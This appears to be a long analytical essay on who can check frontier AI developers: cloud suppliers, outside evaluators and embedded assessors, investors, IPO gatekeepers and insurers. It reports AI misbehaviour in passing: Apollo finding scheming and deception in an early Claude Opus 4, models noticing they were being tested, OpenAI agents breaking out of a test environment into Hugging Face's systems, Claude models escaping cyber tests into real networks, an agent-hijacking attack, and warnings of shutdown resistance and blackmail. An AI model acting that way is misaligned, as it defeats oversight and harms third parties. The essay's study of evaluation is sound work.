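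If Google, Amazon and Microsoft all refused Anthropic at the same time, it could hardly continue at the frontier. It would also lose the marketplaces through which it makes nearly half its sales. But if the three companies agreed to refuse, they would run the same antitrust risk as the memory makers.

Anthropic is trying to make itself less exposed to a refusal. Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, other companies provide the land, the electricity and the staff who run the data centres, while Anthropic leases the computing equipment inside them. A data-centre operator that objected to a training run could still lock Anthropic out, and for some years Anthropic will have more outside companies in its supply chain than it does now. But many of them will be property and power companies, which know less about AI than Amazon does and have no model of their own to protect.

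### What a refusal would cost the supplier

Even a supplier with some power over a developer might not use it. Amazon, for example, would receive about $11 billion a year from Anthropic's minimum payments if they were spread evenly. It has also built the Rainier campus specially for Anthropic's models, which makes the campus what Williamson calls a specific asset, one that would be worth less in another use.

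Amazon also owns part of Anthropic. Its stake and Google's were each worth more than $100 billion at the price of the November share sale, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). If a refusal cut Anthropic's share price by 10 per cent, Amazon would lose over $10 billion on its shares, about as much as a year of minimum payments.

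Refusing could also breach the contract. If Amazon cut off computing it had promised, without the right to do so, that would probably be a breach serious enough to let Anthropic cancel. Amazon could then lose the whole $110 billion and face a claim for damages. A supplier could avoid this risk by delivering late instead of refusing. Data centres often open late, and Microsoft told investors in October that some of the GPU capacity it rents from others was behind schedule, so both outsiders and Anthropic would struggle to tell a deliberate delay from an ordinary one. But Anthropic could hardly change its behaviour in response to a delay if the supplier never told it what the objection was.

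Amazon lacks the milder options that a worried investor can usually try before cutting a company off, such as voting against the directors. Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* explains that Amazon's stake in Anthropic may not exceed 12 per cent, that its shares carry no votes, and that it has neither a board seat nor an observer. Anthropic said in *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, that "strategic business partners" were the main holders of its non-voting Class N shares. The co-founders control 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company can elect a majority of the board.

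These limits stop competitors from running Anthropic, which is a good reason to have them. But they also leave Amazon without a vote it could use instead of refusing to serve Anthropic, and its shares in Anthropic make refusing expensive.

Chip companies acquired the same interest in November, when Broadcom, Nvidia, AMD, TSMC and the memory maker Micron agreed, along with Google and Microsoft, to buy $26 billion of Anthropic's Class N shares, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Nvidia, Microsoft i Google stawiają na Anthropica. Nadchodzi gigantyczny debiut na giełdzie*. Losing Anthropic's business would previously have done TSMC little harm, because other buyers were waiting for its chips. Now it would also reduce the value of TSMC's stake in Anthropic, although the sum is small for a company of TSMC's size.

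Of Anthropic's suppliers, SpaceX has the clearest right to refuse it and would find it easiest to stop supplying it. SpaceX is also a direct rival. It would lose at least $1.25 billion a month, but it trains its own Grok models at Colossus and could use the chips immediately.

### A refusal for safety or for business?

A cloud company that sells its own models may have too much reason to refuse a rival developer, whereas Kraakman worried about gatekeepers with too little. If Google stopped renting TPUs to Anthropic, some of Anthropic's customers would switch to Gemini. Whether or not Claude is safe, Google gains as a shareholder and supplier when Anthropic grows, and may gain as a competitor when Anthropic is held back.

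Anthropic warned investors that the cloud companies might favour their own models, and said that the computing it rents could be "curtailed, repriced, or terminated", as CNA reports. According to press coverage of a leaked draft, including RTTNews' *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (2026), Anthropic was struggling to get enough capacity because Amazon, Google and Microsoft increasingly saw it as a competitor. That is hard to reconcile with contracts worth $276 billion, and a general shortage of chips would explain much of the difficulty. But a supplier can still favour itself, without breaking any promise, when it decides who gets the next data centre.

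AI developers have been quick to withdraw service for business reasons. On 28 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it intended to end access to its models for Cursor, which makes a popular AI programming tool, and proposed 12 November as the cut-off date. SpaceX, which competes with OpenAI through Grok, had bought Cursor. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI's announcement, presented the change of ownership as the occasion for the decision. In June 2025, Anthropic had similarly cut back access to Claude for Windsurf, another programming tool, after reports that OpenAI was about to buy it.

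Both cases involved finished models rather than computing, but they are a fair guide to a supplier's motives. OpenAI was willing to lose a large customer once continuing to serve it meant helping a competitor. Cursor had eleven weeks to prepare and already offered models from several developers, so losing one supplier was unlikely to put it out of business.

Suppose Google cuts off Anthropic and says that a new Claude model is dangerous. Outsiders would want to know whether Google had acted on an independent finding, whether it had held Gemini to the same standard, and whether it would restore service once Anthropic fixed the fault. If Google lacked good answers, Anthropic could plausibly argue in court that a powerful supplier was using safety as an excuse to damage a rival. Even a cloud company that was honestly alarmed would have to expect that lawsuit. A law requiring cloud companies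 to refuse service in specified cases would remove much of the risk, because contracts generally do not oblige anyone to break the law.

### OpenAI and Microsoft

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019 and became its exclusive cloud provider. For more than five years, OpenAI nearly fit the earlier model of a developer that depends on one cloud company, and Microsoft had more power to stop it than any supplier now has to stop Anthropic.

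Microsoft's most famous intervention at OpenAI helped to defeat the board whose job was to oversee the company. In November 2023, the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft, which was protecting a very large investment, offered jobs to Altman and to any employees who wanted to follow him. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, and within days Altman was back and most of the directors who had dismissed him were gone.

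The exclusivity ended in stages. In January 2025, Microsoft accepted a right of first refusal, so OpenAI had to offer it each new block of business before going elsewhere. By October, OpenAI had agreed to buy $300 billion of computing from Oracle over five years, and had made deals with AMD for six gigawatts of computing power and with Nvidia for ten, according to Observer's *Anthropic Strikes Major Compute Deal With Google, Echoing OpenAI’s Chip Alliances* (2025). Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on 28 October 2025, in a settlement in which OpenAI promised to spend another $250 billion with it. Six days later, OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon.

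OpenAI added suppliers because it wanted more computing capacity than one company could build, and there is no sign that it was trying to escape a safety check. Even so, Microsoft, which could once have halted OpenAI's training, became one of several suppliers.

### Who polices the firms that police others?

In *The New Gatekeepers*, Van Loo describes how American regulators have increasingly ordered large companies to police other businesses. Facebook has to watch how app developers handle personal data, for example, and banks have to check the sales practices of the call centres they hire. He calls these companies enforcer-firms. They write inspection rights into their contracts, look for violations and punish the businesses that commit them. Regulators like the arrangement because the companies have staff, money and access that regulators lack. Van Loo worries that a badly designed scheme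 gives a private firm a great deal of power over others without holding it accountable for how it uses that power.

Heim and colleagues' proposal would make cloud companies enforcers, and the largest cloud companies are integrated developers. Google would inspect Anthropic and Meta, which both rent its TPUs. Amazon and Microsoft, which also build their own models, would inspect Anthropic too. Each would learn how much computing its rivals were using and roughly when they were training, which is commercially valuable information. The cloud companies already have "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms", Anthropic wrote in its prospectus, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*.

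One advantage of using a rival as an inspector is that it has a strong motive to look hard. Google might welcome finding a problem at Anthropic. But that motive would make its findings less believable, and the fees Anthropic pays Google and the shares Google holds in Anthropic would still give Google a reason to stay silent.

Such a scheme would mainly burden developers that rent. A small company with a single supplier could lose all its computing if that supplier refused it, and Anthropic could lose a large share of its computing. Google, which has the most computing of its own, would inspect others, but no outside supplier would inspect it. Heim and colleagues would address this gap by counting the computing a firm supplies to itself. Even then, Google's cloud division could close Meta's account over a forbidden training run and rent the chips to someone else, but it would have to ask Sundar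 Pichai, who runs both the cloud division and Google DeepMind, to deal with the same violation by DeepMind.

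## Does a developer need anything from an outside evaluator?

No cloud company oversees Google DeepMind's training runs, but an outside evaluator could, if Google let one in. However, while a developer needs chips and electricity to train a model, the finished model works whether or not anyone has tested it. Suppose an outside evaluation would delay a release by three weeks, and a month is again worth $1 billion. Waiting for the report would cost the developer about $700 million, while releasing the model without it would cost nothing unless a law, a customer or the public penalized the developer for skipping the evaluation.

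### Who does the testing

Developers do most of the testing themselves. An in-house team can examine a model at every stage of training, talk to the people who built it and rerun a test the same day if something goes wrong. The team can recommend a delay, but its managers make the decision.

Contractors test models for a fee, usually under a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI named one, the security company Pattern Labs, in its answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety.

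METR takes no payment from developers. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI give it free access to their models, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Its money comes from other sources, and in August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Developers sometimes share more than the model. For METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, Anthropic provided internal documents, written answers to METR's questions and interviews with key employees.

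Apollo Research specialises in studying scheming, which means a model secretly working against the people in charge of it. Its *Scheming research* lists a July 2026 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that covered deception and sabotage and included pre-release versions.

OpenAI gives Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), early access to its models under voluntary agreements and gets expert help in return, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). In 2025 CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. The CAISI team first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but when it combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents, the attack succeeded about half the time. An attacker could have taken over the computer the agent was using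 and impersonated the user on other websites.

CAISI had early access to the product but did its main testing after the release. The testing let OpenAI fix flaws but gave CAISI no say in whether to release the product.

### Testing that came late or not at all

An outside evaluator needs access to the model, and the developer decides when to grant it. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, METR complained that it had been given less time to test it than it had for an earlier model, o1, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety and told the Future of Life Institute that outside assessors had received early versions of o3 as well as the final candidates. Both accounts can be true, since assessors can receive early versions and still have too little time to test them properly.

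Other models came out before their developers had published any safety results. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 but did not publish its model card, which describes the model and its test results, until August.

Google did much the same with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it released to the public as an experimental model on 25 March 2025, about three weeks before publishing a model card. Critics said the card lacked detail. That August, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking a safety-testing promise it had made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Google replied that it had kept its commitments and that outsiders, including the British institute, had tested the model. It disclosed more with Gemini 3 in November 2025, saying that the institute had received early access and that Apollo Research was among the independent assessors.

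METR's list of model evaluation reports goes back to 2023 and includes Chinese models that it tested without their makers' help, but no Gemini model. Google took part, with Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, in a pilot study of whether AI agents used inside the companies might escape control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that, apart from exceptions it notes, none of the companies removed anything important to its conclusions. Google therefore gives outside evaluators some access, but it has seldom let them publish a detailed report on a particular model.

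Even a detailed review can come too late to affect a model's release. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026. In March, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's report on the risk that the model would commit sabotage. METR had seen an unredacted copy and thought the report presented the evidence clearly on the whole. In May, when Opus 4.6 had been on sale for three months, METR (2026) reviewed a different report more harshly. Anthropic had argued in it that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research, and METR did not think the report "adequately supports its conclusion".

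Confidentiality agreements can also give the developer a say in what the evaluator publishes. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol with unusually good access, including the model's unedited reasoning and a version without the usual safeguards. But OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about the results.

The investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, illustrates how far evaluators depend on a developer's goodwill. OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment and into the website's systems. The non-profits METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public*, they made three visits totalling six days and received a fuller set of records only on the last visit, after pointing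 out gaps. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. But they also said that the risk of deterring other developers from inviting evaluators had affected how they wrote and redacted the report.

Developers can also stop outside tests. Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations in July 2026. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* recounts that Claude models had escaped supposedly sealed cybersecurity tests and entered other organisations' real systems. Anthropic had a good reason to stop, since the tests had become dangerous. But it did not need an evaluator's consent to do so, and evaluators had no similar power to halt a release without Anthropic's agreement.

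### Has a missing report ever stopped a release?

No developer is widely known to have cancelled or postponed a release because an outside evaluator would not give it a favourable report. The two closest tests of this both involved Apollo Research and Anthropic.

In 2025 Apollo tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and found so much scheming and deception that it advised Anthropic not to deploy that version, even internally. Anthropic worked on the problem and released a later version in May, but it might have done so without Apollo's advice. Anthropic said its own staff had seen much the same behaviour, and developers do not normally release early versions.

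In January 2026 Apollo received early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 less than two weeks before the release. It found no serious misbehaviour in preliminary tests, but the model often remarked that it seemed to be in a test. A model may behave better than usual when it notices a test, so Apollo doubted that it could learn much without new experiments, which would take a long time. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment, and Anthropic disclosed this but still released the model.

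Apollo had withheld a favourable report because it lacked evidence, which is a milder signal than finding a fault. A developer might react differently to a clear warning about a finished model. Developers may also make changes quietly after a private warning, and the public would not hear of a release dropped at the planning stage. Still, Apollo could not stop the release, because Anthropic did not need its approval.

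In 2024 OpenAI gave a committee of its board the authority to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns, according to SD Times' *OpenAI announces changes to its safety and security practices*. An outside evaluator could therefore delay a release by persuading the committee, but the committee could also ignore the evaluator.

### The case for testing in-house

Developers can make a strong case for relying mainly on their own staff, partly because staff can work faster. An in-house tester already has a computer, a pass and a working knowledge of the code, while an outsider may spend the first week of a three-week evaluation getting the software to run.

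Developers' concerns about secrecy are harder for an evaluator to address. According to Reuters, developers fear that evaluators working in their offices could carry valuable ideas to a rival, because the same organisation may test several companies' models. Hackers also target evaluators. METR has disclosed that attackers stole a key it used for publicly available models and later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

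Developers also have more skilled people. Even with its new funding, METR has struggled to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. The Hugging Face investigators had so much material to read that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) treats this as a reason to doubt the study was complete.

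Evaluators reply that many of these weaknesses come from how developers give them access. A team with two days on site will be slow and will miss things. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version, shortly before release, could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the trouble began much earlier in development. A model can do harm while only the developer's staff are using it, and the danger depends partly on how well the developer monitors it, which an outsider given only the finished model cannot check.

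Both sides accept that in-house teams know more than outsiders. But managers can still overrule those teams, or the teams can learn not to raise certain subjects, as some of Boeing's in-house certifiers did. Developers and evaluators have both started to favour placing outsiders inside the company, where they can see what the in-house team sees without working for the company's managers.

### Embedded evaluators

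On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to bring in embedded evaluators, who would have standing access inside the company and could publish their main findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and spoke of "employee-like access". Later that month both companies, along with Google and others, signed a voluntary White House accord that included independent evaluation but no details of how it would work.

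Anthropic and OpenAI gave up control reluctantly. Two people told Reuters that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not approve whole reports.

Anthropic's agreement with METR, announced on 15 October, largely kept Amodei's promise. Six METR employees have desks, company computers and about the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legal advice or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can demand redactions of a few agreed kinds. METR can object to these in public without revealing what it had to remove. To prevent leaks, METR keeps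 the team's work from its other researchers, even those working with Anthropic on other projects, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

OpenAI announced a narrower programme on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months. Transluce, a non-profit that studies how AI models behave, has six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's own alignment tests. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, which OpenAI acknowledged was less than METR had proposed. Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside AI models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers and publish some of what it learns.

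Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledges the pilot's limits. Transluce takes no fee, but OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, and their access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may not publish results about such models. This is a serious gap because Apollo and others expect some of the worst risks to appear first in internal use.

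| Evaluator | Developer | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Six people, roughly equal to in-house risk staff | Narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | Anthropic must approve |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Six people for four months, with agreed limits | Redaction of confidential information; limits on using what employees say |
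| Transluce | OpenAI | Six weeks with selected models and tests | Redaction of confidential information; nothing on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Model internals during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

Critics focused on the limits on talking to employees. Apollo's team can speak freely only to people OpenAI has approved, and must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation with others. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to meet more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

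Apollo also cannot publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes these terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). He welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that OpenAI had not met Altman's September pledge. That conclusion seems right, although the programme goes well beyond what outsiders had in 2025. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly what it could not examine, so readers should at least learn where the gaps are.

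None of the evaluators has announced a right to delay a training run or a release. They can inspect, and most of them can publish what they find. In June, Amodei had called for a government agency that could block or withdraw dangerous models, according to The Decoder. But the only step Anthropic has committed to taking alone is working with the evaluators. According to Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus, Anthropic will slow development only if the rest of the industry does too.

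Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. A bank examiner works for an authority that can revoke a bank's licence or order it to change, whereas METR has no authority over Anthropic. If an embedded team found something alarming the day before a release, it could tell Anthropic's managers and later the public, but it could not block the release.

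OpenAI's arrangement with Transluce comes closest to giving an outside evaluator a way to block a release. Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the board committee that can delay releases, and it can raise disputes about access with the committee. This is better than depending on the managers who want to launch the model, but the committee is still part of OpenAI.

### Choosing among evaluators

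Anthropic and OpenAI each chose their own evaluators. A developer with that choice can avoid a strict evaluator by picking a more accommodating one, as Gab did with registrars, instead of skipping outside testing.

Suppose each evaluator has a 40 per cent chance of giving a borderline model a favourable report. If a developer secretly hires three and publishes only the best result, its chance of getting at least one favourable report is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78 per cent. With five evaluators, the chance rises to 92 per cent. The 40 per cent figure is invented, and the calculation treats the evaluators' judgements as independent. In practice, evaluators use similar tests and would tend to agree, so the developer would gain less from hiring several. Confidentiality agreements that let the developer suppress reports make it easier to publish selectively.

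There is no public evidence that Anthropic or OpenAI has chosen evaluators to avoid criticism. METR and Apollo had both criticised Anthropic's models or reports, and Anthropic still gave METR the best access of any embedded evaluator. A developer trying to avoid criticism would probably have chosen a different evaluator.

A developer can also steer the results less blatantly by deciding how much access each evaluator gets. Anthropic has three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier, where SecureBio started, do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic says it needs time to build a working relationship with newcomers, which is reasonable, but it means they have to please Anthropic before they are free to criticise it.

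Business ties can have the same effect. Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator was Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic pays for the work, and the two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide. Accenture could put far more people on the job than a small non-profit, but a harsh report might endanger a much larger commercial relationship. Auditors who sold other services to their clients faced the same conflict of interest. OpenAI may have a similar problem with Goodfire, which it reportedly considered buying for over $5 billion, although Mowshowitz relays that Goodfire said no.

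A rival developer could also substitute for an outside evaluator. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of each other's models, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* reports. Each relaxed some of its safeguards for the tests. A rival has the skill and the motive to find faults. But the two companies tested models that were already public, and neither is likely to show the other its next model before release.

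By agreeing on minimum terms, evaluators can make it harder for developers to shop around for a weaker inspection. More than 200 researchers have signed a public letter asking for broad access, independent control over findings and protection from retaliation. If every respected evaluator insisted on those terms, a developer that wanted a weaker inspection would have to hire someone less credible. But the developer could still hire any evaluator willing to accept worse terms, or use no outside evaluator at all.

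### What an in-house team cannot copy

An integrated developer can acquire most of what outside evaluators know by hiring METR's researchers, since it can offer them higher pay and better computers. But they would no longer be independent, because the developer's managers would set their pay and many of the researchers would own shares in the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) accepts this, and says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially.

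Outside evaluators can easily lose their independence too. METR takes no money from developers, but it needs them to keep granting it access. Rumman Chowdhury, a former American science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". An evaluator that has its own funding and works with several developers can keep operating if one of them cuts it off, so it is more independent than a contractor with a single client.

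Governments hold some knowledge that even a rich developer cannot buy. Much of what is known about designing nuclear weapons is secret by law, so a private company cannot just hire a weapons scientist to check whether its model reveals any of it. Since 2024, Anthropic has worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration to test Claude for this risk and, later, to build a filter for dangerous nuclear questions. If the agency stopped helping, Anthropic could not replace the agency's knowledge, but it could still release the model, perhaps after making Claude refuse far more questions about nuclear physics than necessary. That would annoy some students and engineers, but it would harm Anthropic much less than abandoning the model.

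Public credibility matters more commercially. Google can test Gemini as thoroughly as anyone, but outsiders who see only the conclusion can't tell a thorough internal test from a careless one. A favourable METR report is worth something because METR might have written an unfavourable one. Its value depends on who asks to see it. A developer loses little by going without one if customers, insurers and investors will deal with it anyway.

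## Do investors, insurers and customers hold any power to refuse?

Investors might have more power over AI developers than evaluators do, because training a frontier model takes a great deal of money. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026, before it sold any shares to the public. Investors who thought its models too dangerous could have refused to invest. Alphabet looks less exposed to such refusals, because Google's advertising business pays for much of what it builds.

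### Earnings and outside capital

Alphabet's operations generated $42.3 billion in cash in the third quarter of 2026, and it spent $51.4 billion on buildings and equipment, according to IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss*. More than half of the $9.1 billion shortfall came from paying an old European fine. But Fortune (2026) reported that Alphabet had also run short in the second quarter, for the first time in its history. Analysts expect the shortfalls to continue until the quarter ending in September 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026).

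Alphabet turned to investors for the rest. In the first half of 2026, it borrowed $56.2 billion and sold $30.5 billion of ordinary shares and $19.1 billion of preferred shares that will convert into ordinary ones. It also stopped buying back its own shares, on which it had spent $28.3 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter, it sold another $28.7 billion of bonds and $12.4 billion of shares. Alphabet thus raised about $147 billion in nine months, more than Anthropic had raised in its first five years.

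Alphabet's long-term debt rose from $46.5 billion at the end of 2025 to $125.1 billion at the end of September, according to *Alphabet Anleihe* (2026). In November it borrowed another €6 billion and then C$6 billion, Reuters' *Alphabet raises $6 billion in Canadian bond offering* (2026) reports.

Even so, Alphabet could manage if every investor refused to fund it. In the third quarter, it could have covered its capital spending with the cash it generated by cutting that spending by about 18 per cent. It could also have drawn on its savings, which stood at $265.1 billion in cash and securities at the end of September. About $80 billion of its holdings in June were SpaceX shares that it could not yet freely sell. Excluding that amount, its savings would cover a shortfall of $9.1 billion a quarter for five years. They would run out sooner if spending grows in 2027, as Alphabet expects, but not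 soon enough to stop a training run that takes months.

Anthropic has less to fall back on. It must pay $69.8 billion of its commitments within twelve months, according to The Tech Portal. That is slightly more than a year's revenue at its third-quarter rate. But investors have already given it the money. Anthropic had about $132 billion at the end of September and received roughly $105 billion more, before fees, from its share sales in November. Without further investment, it could still pay the next year's commitments three times over. Investors who refuse now are too late to stop that spending, much like a foundry that stops deliveries after Google has installed its chips.

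OpenAI is still private and publishes no comparable accounts. It was rushing to secure investors' commitments before Anthropic's listing, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), and may list its own shares in 2027. Of the three companies, it probably depends most on its next round of funding.

Lenders are also easy to replace. Alphabet's $25 billion bond sale in August attracted about $115 billion of orders (Dina, 2026, *Alphabet raises $25bn in bonds to fund its AI build-out*). If investors had withheld three-quarters of those orders on principle, Alphabet could still have sold every bond. The real margin was smaller, because investors often order more bonds than they expect to get, and Alphabet had to offer higher yields. Bloomberg's *AI Bond Binge Overwhelms Wall Street, Pushes Alphabet Abroad* had already described signs of strain in May, when Alphabet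 was borrowing in euros, Canadian dollars and yen to avoid flooding the American market.

That strain concerned how much debt investors could absorb. A lender worried about one training run cannot withhold money from that run alone. Alphabet sold its third-quarter bonds for "general corporate purposes", so the same money could pay for a data centre, a film licence for YouTube or a forbidden model.

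Shareholders have already tried to restrain Alphabet's spending, which they care about more than most safety questions. Alphabet's shares fell nearly 7 per cent in July, after the first negative quarter, and more than 10 per cent in after-hours trading in October, when profits also disappointed. The company still planned to spend $195 billion to $205 billion in 2026 and significantly more in 2027.

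### What a share offering requires

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public needs outsiders to cooperate. An independent accounting firm has to audit its accounts. Underwriters, the banks that buy the shares and resell them to investors, check the prospectus because investors can sue them if it is false. A stock exchange has to admit the shares, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has to let the registration take effect before any sale.

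Kraakman and Coffee mainly had these gatekeepers in mind. Anthropic sent the SEC a confidential draft in June 2026 and said then that it could go public only after the SEC finished its review. Its shares began trading about five months later.

However, these outsiders check what a company tells investors, and none of them has the job of deciding whether its models are safe. The auditor tests whether the revenue is real. The exchange has rules about a company's size and how its board works. The SEC checks for missing or misleading information, and even a very risky business can sell shares if it fills the gaps and corrects what is misleading. Anthropic had to state on the cover of its prospectus that no regulator had "approved or disapproved of these securities", and that claiming otherwise is a crime.

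Anthropic warned in its IPO filing that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that its models might resist being shut down or resort to blackmail, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. These warnings helped Anthropic meet disclosure requirements. Investors can sue a company that hides a danger, but they have a much weaker case if the company described the danger before they bought shares.

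Disclosure still has some safety benefit. A developer that made a false claim about its safety testing in a prospectus could face an expensive lawsuit, so its underwriters and lawyers have a reason to check such claims. Outsiders also learn more about the company. For example, much of what the public knows about Anthropic's cloud contracts comes from the prospectus.

No single underwriter could have stopped the offering. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley led a group of 22, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The group stood to earn $550 million, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026), so a bank that declined on principle would have left more of that money to the others.

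Anthropic had planned to sell about 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, but investor demand let it increase the offering to 980 million at $83. About 956 million came from the company and the rest from its co-founders, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The offering raised $81.3 billion, the most on record, and Anthropic's suppliers and other partners separately bought $26 billion of shares. The shares closed their first day at $97.17, 17 per cent above the offer price.

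In early October, prospective buyers thought Anthropic might be worth up to $2 trillion, but by November some were considering $1.1 trillion, according to The Paypers. The estimates fell after a briefing on the company's finances and a sharp drop in technology shares. There is no sign that the warnings about catastrophe contributed much to the fall.

Many of the later buyers will be funds that track a stock-market index, which buy whatever the index contains without judging the company. The analytics firm Intropic expects these funds to account for up to 30 per cent of the offered shares by the end of the year.

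A developer can also avoid a public offering by staying private, as Anthropic did for five years and OpenAI still does. Alphabet, listed since 2004, faces less scrutiny each time it sells new securities, because a company of its size and record can usually issue bonds and shares under a standing registration without waiting for the SEC to review them.

### Shares without control

Investors who own shares can normally vote to replace directors who take reckless risks. Anthropic has divided its shares so that they cannot do this.

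| Class | Main holders | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public | One per share, together 49.9% on most matters |
| F | The seven co-founders, through a jointly owned company | 50.1% on most matters |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of the seven directors |
| N | Strategic partners | None, with narrow legal exceptions |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters |

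The founders' single Class F share keeps its 50.1 per cent of the vote however many shares Anthropic issues. The co-founders decide by majority how to use it, so any four of them can outvote everyone else, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. The arrangement starts to end only if the number of founders at the company stays below three for 90 consecutive days, after which there is a 450-day transition.

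The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has places for five trustees, comes closer to being a gatekeeper than METR does. Its majority on the board could dismiss the chief executive or order a delay, which METR can't do. But the trustees don't manage the company from day to day, and the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, according to Mowshowitz. He thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. OpenAI's experience in 2023 also suggests that a board may struggle to use its formal powers against a chief executive whom employees and investors support.

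Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have similar protection. They hold most of the company's Class B shares, which carry ten votes each. Class A shares carry one vote each, and Class C shares carry none. In January 2026 Alphabet had 837 million Class B shares and 5,822 million Class A shares, so the Class B shares had about 59 per cent of the votes.

Founder control can also make a company safer if the founders are more cautious than the investors. Anthropic told investors that its structure might lead to decisions that conflict with their financial interests, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Shareholders could not force the founders to release a model early. But safety then depends on the founders' judgement, and outside shareholders who disagree can only sell their shares.

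For years, activist shareholders raised children's safety at Meta's annual meetings, and the company resisted them. They never had the votes to make Meta act, because its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, controls most of them. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, so the activists had been right that it was a serious risk to the company.

### What insurers have begun to exclude

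Insurers are more used to refusing risks than most investors are, and some have started refusing to cover AI. In January 2026 the company that drafts standard policies for much of the American market introduced optional exclusions for generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content). The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and harms such as defamation from a business's general liability policy, according to National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight*. A narrower version removes cover only for harms such as defamation.

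*The coverage gap*, published by aicentral, reports that AIG, WR Berkley and Great American asked state regulators to let them exclude AI claims. Berkley's exclusion would apply to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its exclusion.

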